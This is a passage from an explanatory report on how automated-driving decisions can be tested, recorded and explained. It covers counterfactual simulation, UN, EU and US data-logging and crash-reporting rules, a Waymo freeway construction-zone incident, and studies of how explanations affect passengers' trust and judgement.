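A better test would erase the pedestrian from the whole sequence and let the model drive through it again. If the car then drove differently, its cameras would film the street from new positions, so editing the recorded images is not enough. NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator can generate views from new positions using recorded drives, and *Alpamayo-R1* uses it to test the model's driving in 20-second runs. The images become less reliable as the car strays from its recorded route, so NVIDIA leaves out incidents more than 4 metres from that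 route. Other road users repeat their recorded movements and do not react to the car.

Even then, erasing the pedestrian would show only that their presence changed how the car drove. To test whether their approach mattered, a researcher would have to keep them in the scene and change how they move, for example by having them stand at the kerb for all eight seconds.

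## Records and explanations for investigators, regulators and passengers

Researchers can erase a pedestrian from a recorded drive and rerun the model only if somebody kept the recording, the software and the model's other inputs. After a crash on a public road, an investigator has only what the car stored and what the company hands over. The main rules on data storage and disclosure require information about what happened and when, but none requires a saliency map, a scene graph or a reason for each driving decision.

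### Event logs

*UN Regulation No 157* (2021) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control speed for long periods without further commands from the driver. According to MarkLines, which publishes a copy, the original text limited these systems to 60 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. A car driving under these limits should therefore never encounter a pedestrian who walks towards the road for eight seconds.

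The regulation requires a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which records when the system was switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, or began an emergency manoeuvre. Some entries include a reason, such as the driver taking hold of the steering, which switched the system off. These reasons explain changes of control but not why the car braked or swerved. The log must also identify the software version running at the time, which matters to anyone who wants to rerun the model later.

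This fits the purpose regulators had in mind. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, reports that the responsible UN working party saw the data's main uses as monitoring safety and identifying when the automated system was in control. People may also use the data to settle liability, but that was not the main goal. The UK's Vehicle Certification Agency asks manufacturers how to download the data and how long the car keeps it.

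In the EU, fully automated vehicles must meet the type-approval rules in Regulation 2022/1426 before the manufacturer can sell them. The regulation does not cover lane-keeping systems, which fall under the UN regulation. The EU regulation also relies on a log of events, with additions for cars without a driver, such as requests to a remote operator.

The Tempe investigators would have learned very little from a log of this kind. It could have confirmed that the automated system was in control, but it would not have recorded the changing labels or the discarded tracking history.

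### Fourteen seconds of images

Newer UN rules require much more. In June 2026, a UN forum approved two texts that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. One of them, Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object. A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects it to take effect in January 2027.

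The regulation relies less on fixed tests than on how manufacturers manage safety and monitor cars in use, and on the safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. It also includes a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). A guidance document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs describes a log of events, such as the system leaving the conditions it was designed for, and a continuous record around a triggering event, such as a collision. The continuous record includes the car's motion and sensor data.

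Camera images are part of the second kind. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an April correction that requires them from 7 seconds before the triggering event to 7 seconds after it. If a car hit the pedestrian at the end of the eight-second walk, the images would cover all but the first second of the walk. They would also cover all 5.6 seconds of the Tempe timeline, although the woman was barely visible on camera for most of that time.

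The working group also agreed on a definition of "detected objects" for the recording rules. Records of these objects may be more useful than the images. If the record includes each object's position and a consistent identity over time, an investigator can build a QXG from it after the crash. The list of objects also takes up less space than the graph, so regulators would gain little by requiring the graph itself.

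The sampling rate also matters. A pedestrian moves about 70 centimetres between samples at two samples per second, and about 14 centimetres at ten. In Tempe, the predicted path changed within a tenth of a second, and a record with two samples per second could easily have missed the change. The same UN group chose ten samples per second over two for the next version of the event data recorder, a separate device that stores crash data. GlobalAutoRegs reports that industry objected to the burden, while regulators argued that accident reconstruction needed the higher rate.

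Making a faithful heat map from the record would be harder, because the investigator would have to rerun the model. That would require the same software, images from every camera the model used, any lidar and radar data, and, for a model that samples its paths, the random seed. Fourteen seconds is long enough, since Alpamayo receives only 0.4 seconds of images. But a compressed video from one camera could be useless for rerunning the model, even if it shows a person what happened.

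### Crash reports in the United States

The United States takes part in the UN work through a different agreement, from 1998. According to the *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, member countries are expected to start their own process for adopting the rules but can give notice that they will not.

For now, NHTSA collects information about automated driving mainly by requiring companies to report crashes. Under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company must file a report if the automated system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash began. The report is due within five days if somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, a vehicle struck a pedestrian or cyclist, or, for automated driving systems, a vehicle had to be towed. Less serious crashes involving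 automated driving systems go into monthly reports, usually if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

The 30-second window determines only whether the company has to report, and doesn't require the car to store 30 seconds of data. The report includes a written narrative, which is the natural place for an explanation, but the company writes it. The company can also ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the narrative, the software version, and whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for. NHTSA may refuse, but these three fields would be the most useful to an outsider trying to work out why the crash happened.

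| Rule | What it asks for | Time span |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Log of events, some with a reason for a change of control | One moment per event |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Log of events, including requests to a remote operator | One moment per event |
| Draft UN Regulation 185 | Log of events, plus vehicle motion, sensor information and camera images around a trigger | For images, 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after |
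| US crash-reporting order | Report with a company's written narrative | Applies if the system was engaged in the last 30 seconds |

### Waymo and the closure on Route 101

A recent case in California shows how little of this reaches the public. On 11 November 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The order restricts Waymo's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides in the rest of the country (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

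The fullest public account came from the regulator, the DMV. Its spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident that week, a Waymo car appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers hold traffic back. Groveman added that similar incidents on 18 May had already led to restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo's own wording was "recent freeway construction zone encounters", as quoted in FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* also mentions a widely shared clip of the traffic break.

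Groveman's account gives the place, the number of cars and the outcome, but not why the cars drove in. They may have failed to detect the cones, or detected them and still treated the lane as open. They may have followed another vehicle, or relied on a map that did not include the closure. Each fault needs a different repair.

A heat map that highlighted the cones would count against the first possibility but leave the other three open. A QXG could describe cones passing close by on one side, but it doesn't represent lanes, so it could not show that the car was on the wrong side of the cones. The most informative test would be to move or delete the cones, as Gerstenecker and colleagues did with PlanT 2.0. Waymo could do this with its own recordings and, because three cars were in the same closure, check whether the same edit changes what all three do.

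The DMV has not publicly asked for this kind of explanation. Its restriction stays until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action, which means showing that the cars now behave differently. This is sensible because even a convincing explanation would not keep cars out of construction zones. But Waymo had already taken corrective action after May, and similar incidents happened again. Either it had misdiagnosed the fault or the repair was incomplete, and there is too little public information to tell which.

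The reporting rules also leave out cases like this one. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The federal order requires reports only of crashes, so it does not require one when a car drives among construction workers without contributing to a crash. NHTSA can still investigate such incidents by other means. In March 2026, the UN group was discussing near misses as part of a second phase of work on its recording rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it still had to clarify the concepts involved and how they would contribute to safety.

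### Reasons for passengers

A passenger needs much less information than an investigator, and usually needs it during the ride. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza (2022) points out that some cars already display the objects around them and the planned path. These displays do not answer questions such as "why did it stop?" or "why didn't it turn?".

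Omeiza argues that an explanation for passengers must be easy to understand and name a cause. In a study with 101 people, he examined which explanations passengers need in different driving situations, using a quiz and ratings of trust and explanation quality. His programs build their sentences from what the car did, what it observed and which road rule applied. "The car stopped because the light ahead is red" states the action and the observation and implies the rule. A QXG includes objects and movements but not traffic lights or rules, so a program could not build this sentence from a QXG alone.

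He is sceptical of heat maps for passengers. He argues that a map of where the model is attending would hardly give a passenger a clear message that calls for an immediate response, and he cites evidence from Adebayo and colleagues that some maps are unreliable. The argument is reasonable, but he bases it on what heat maps look like, not on a test in which passengers used them.

In a second experiment, Omeiza and colleagues put 39 people in a driving simulator and varied how specific the spoken explanations were and how often the car's perception was wrong. They published the results in *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024). Passengers felt safer with specific explanations when perception made few errors. When it made many, specific explanations revealed them and passengers became more anxious. Vague explanations hid the errors but did not make passengers feel safe.

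The anxiety is not necessarily a bad result, because a passenger who worries when the car repeatedly misidentifies what is in front of it understands the situation better than one who stays calm. A company that chose its explanations by how relaxed passengers felt would be tempted to leave out the details that reveal faults.

### Showing what the car detects

Colley and colleagues tested a visual alternative in *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021). Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of an image to a class, such as "pedestrian" or "road", and the display colours the scene by class. The display can look like a heat map, but its colours show what the car has recognised, not what influenced its driving.

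Two online studies tested colours laid over the view of the road, one with 32 people and a simulated drive, the other with 41 people and a real video. The colours improved situation awareness, or people's grasp of what was around the car, while mental effort stayed low. This is encouraging for displays of detected objects, but the participants were watching videos, so the studies cannot show whether anyone would notice a pedestrian missing from the display during a long, boring ride.

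A display like this is most useful for catching perception errors. If it leaves a cyclist uncoloured, a passenger can see that something is wrong. It is much less useful when the car detects an object but predicts its movement badly. In Tempe, the software detected an object for most of the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, so the display might have looked reassuring.

Verbal explanations can also help or hinder drivers, depending on their content. In *Why did my car just do that?* (2015), Koo and colleagues had 64 people drive a simulator in which the car sometimes braked by itself. People drove poorly when messages described only the action ("the car is braking"). They preferred messages that gave the reason ("obstacle ahead"), and drove better with them. They drove most safely when they received both kinds, but they also had more negative feelings.

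### Trust and better judgement

Higher trust is an improvement only if the car deserves it. Suppose people watch a series of manoeuvres, some correct and some faulty, and decide whether to accept each one. A simple measure of their judgement is

D = share of correct manoeuvres accepted − share of faulty manoeuvres accepted

Without explanations, people might accept 70% of the correct manoeuvres and 30% of the faulty ones, so D is 40 percentage points. With explanations, they might accept 90% and 60%. D then falls to 30 points, and people accept twice as many faulty manoeuvres as before. This would probably still look like a success on a questionnaire, because they trust the car more in both cases.

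Most of the studies above do not report anything like D. The study by Omeiza and colleagues comes closest because it varied how often the car was wrong, but its main results are about feelings of safety and anxiety.

Kaufman and colleagues' *What Did My Car Say?* (2024) suggests why ratings are risky as a substitute. They showed 232 people simulated drives with explanations that were sometimes wrong. Errors in the explanations lowered people's confidence in the car's driving, even though the driving was identical. That reaction makes sense if the same computation produces both the explanation and the driving, because an error in the explanation is then evidence of a problem in the driving. If a separate program writes the explanation, as in many of the systems covered earlier, people may lose confidence in a car that drives well or gain confidence in one that drives badly.

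Zablocki reports an experiment that measures judgement more directly, in which people looked for a hidden flaw in a driving model. But it used still images, involved only 40 people, and tested neither heat maps nor relational graphs.

No published study appears to have compared heat maps with relational or verbal descriptions of the same drives and measured which better helps people notice when the car is wrong. Omeiza's objection to heat maps and Belmecheri and colleagues' case for graphs both depend on that comparison. Researchers could make the comparison by giving separate groups different kinds of explanation for a driving model with a known fault, such as PlanT 2.0, and calculating D for each group.

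The results might differ between audiences. A robotaxi passenger is not supposed to take over driving, so a short sentence that is true and calming may be enough. A safety operator has to decide within a second or two whether to intervene, so a heat map that takes three seconds to read would be useless even if it raised D in a laboratory. An investigator can spend weeks on the same seven seconds and could use the images, the object list and a rerun of the model together.
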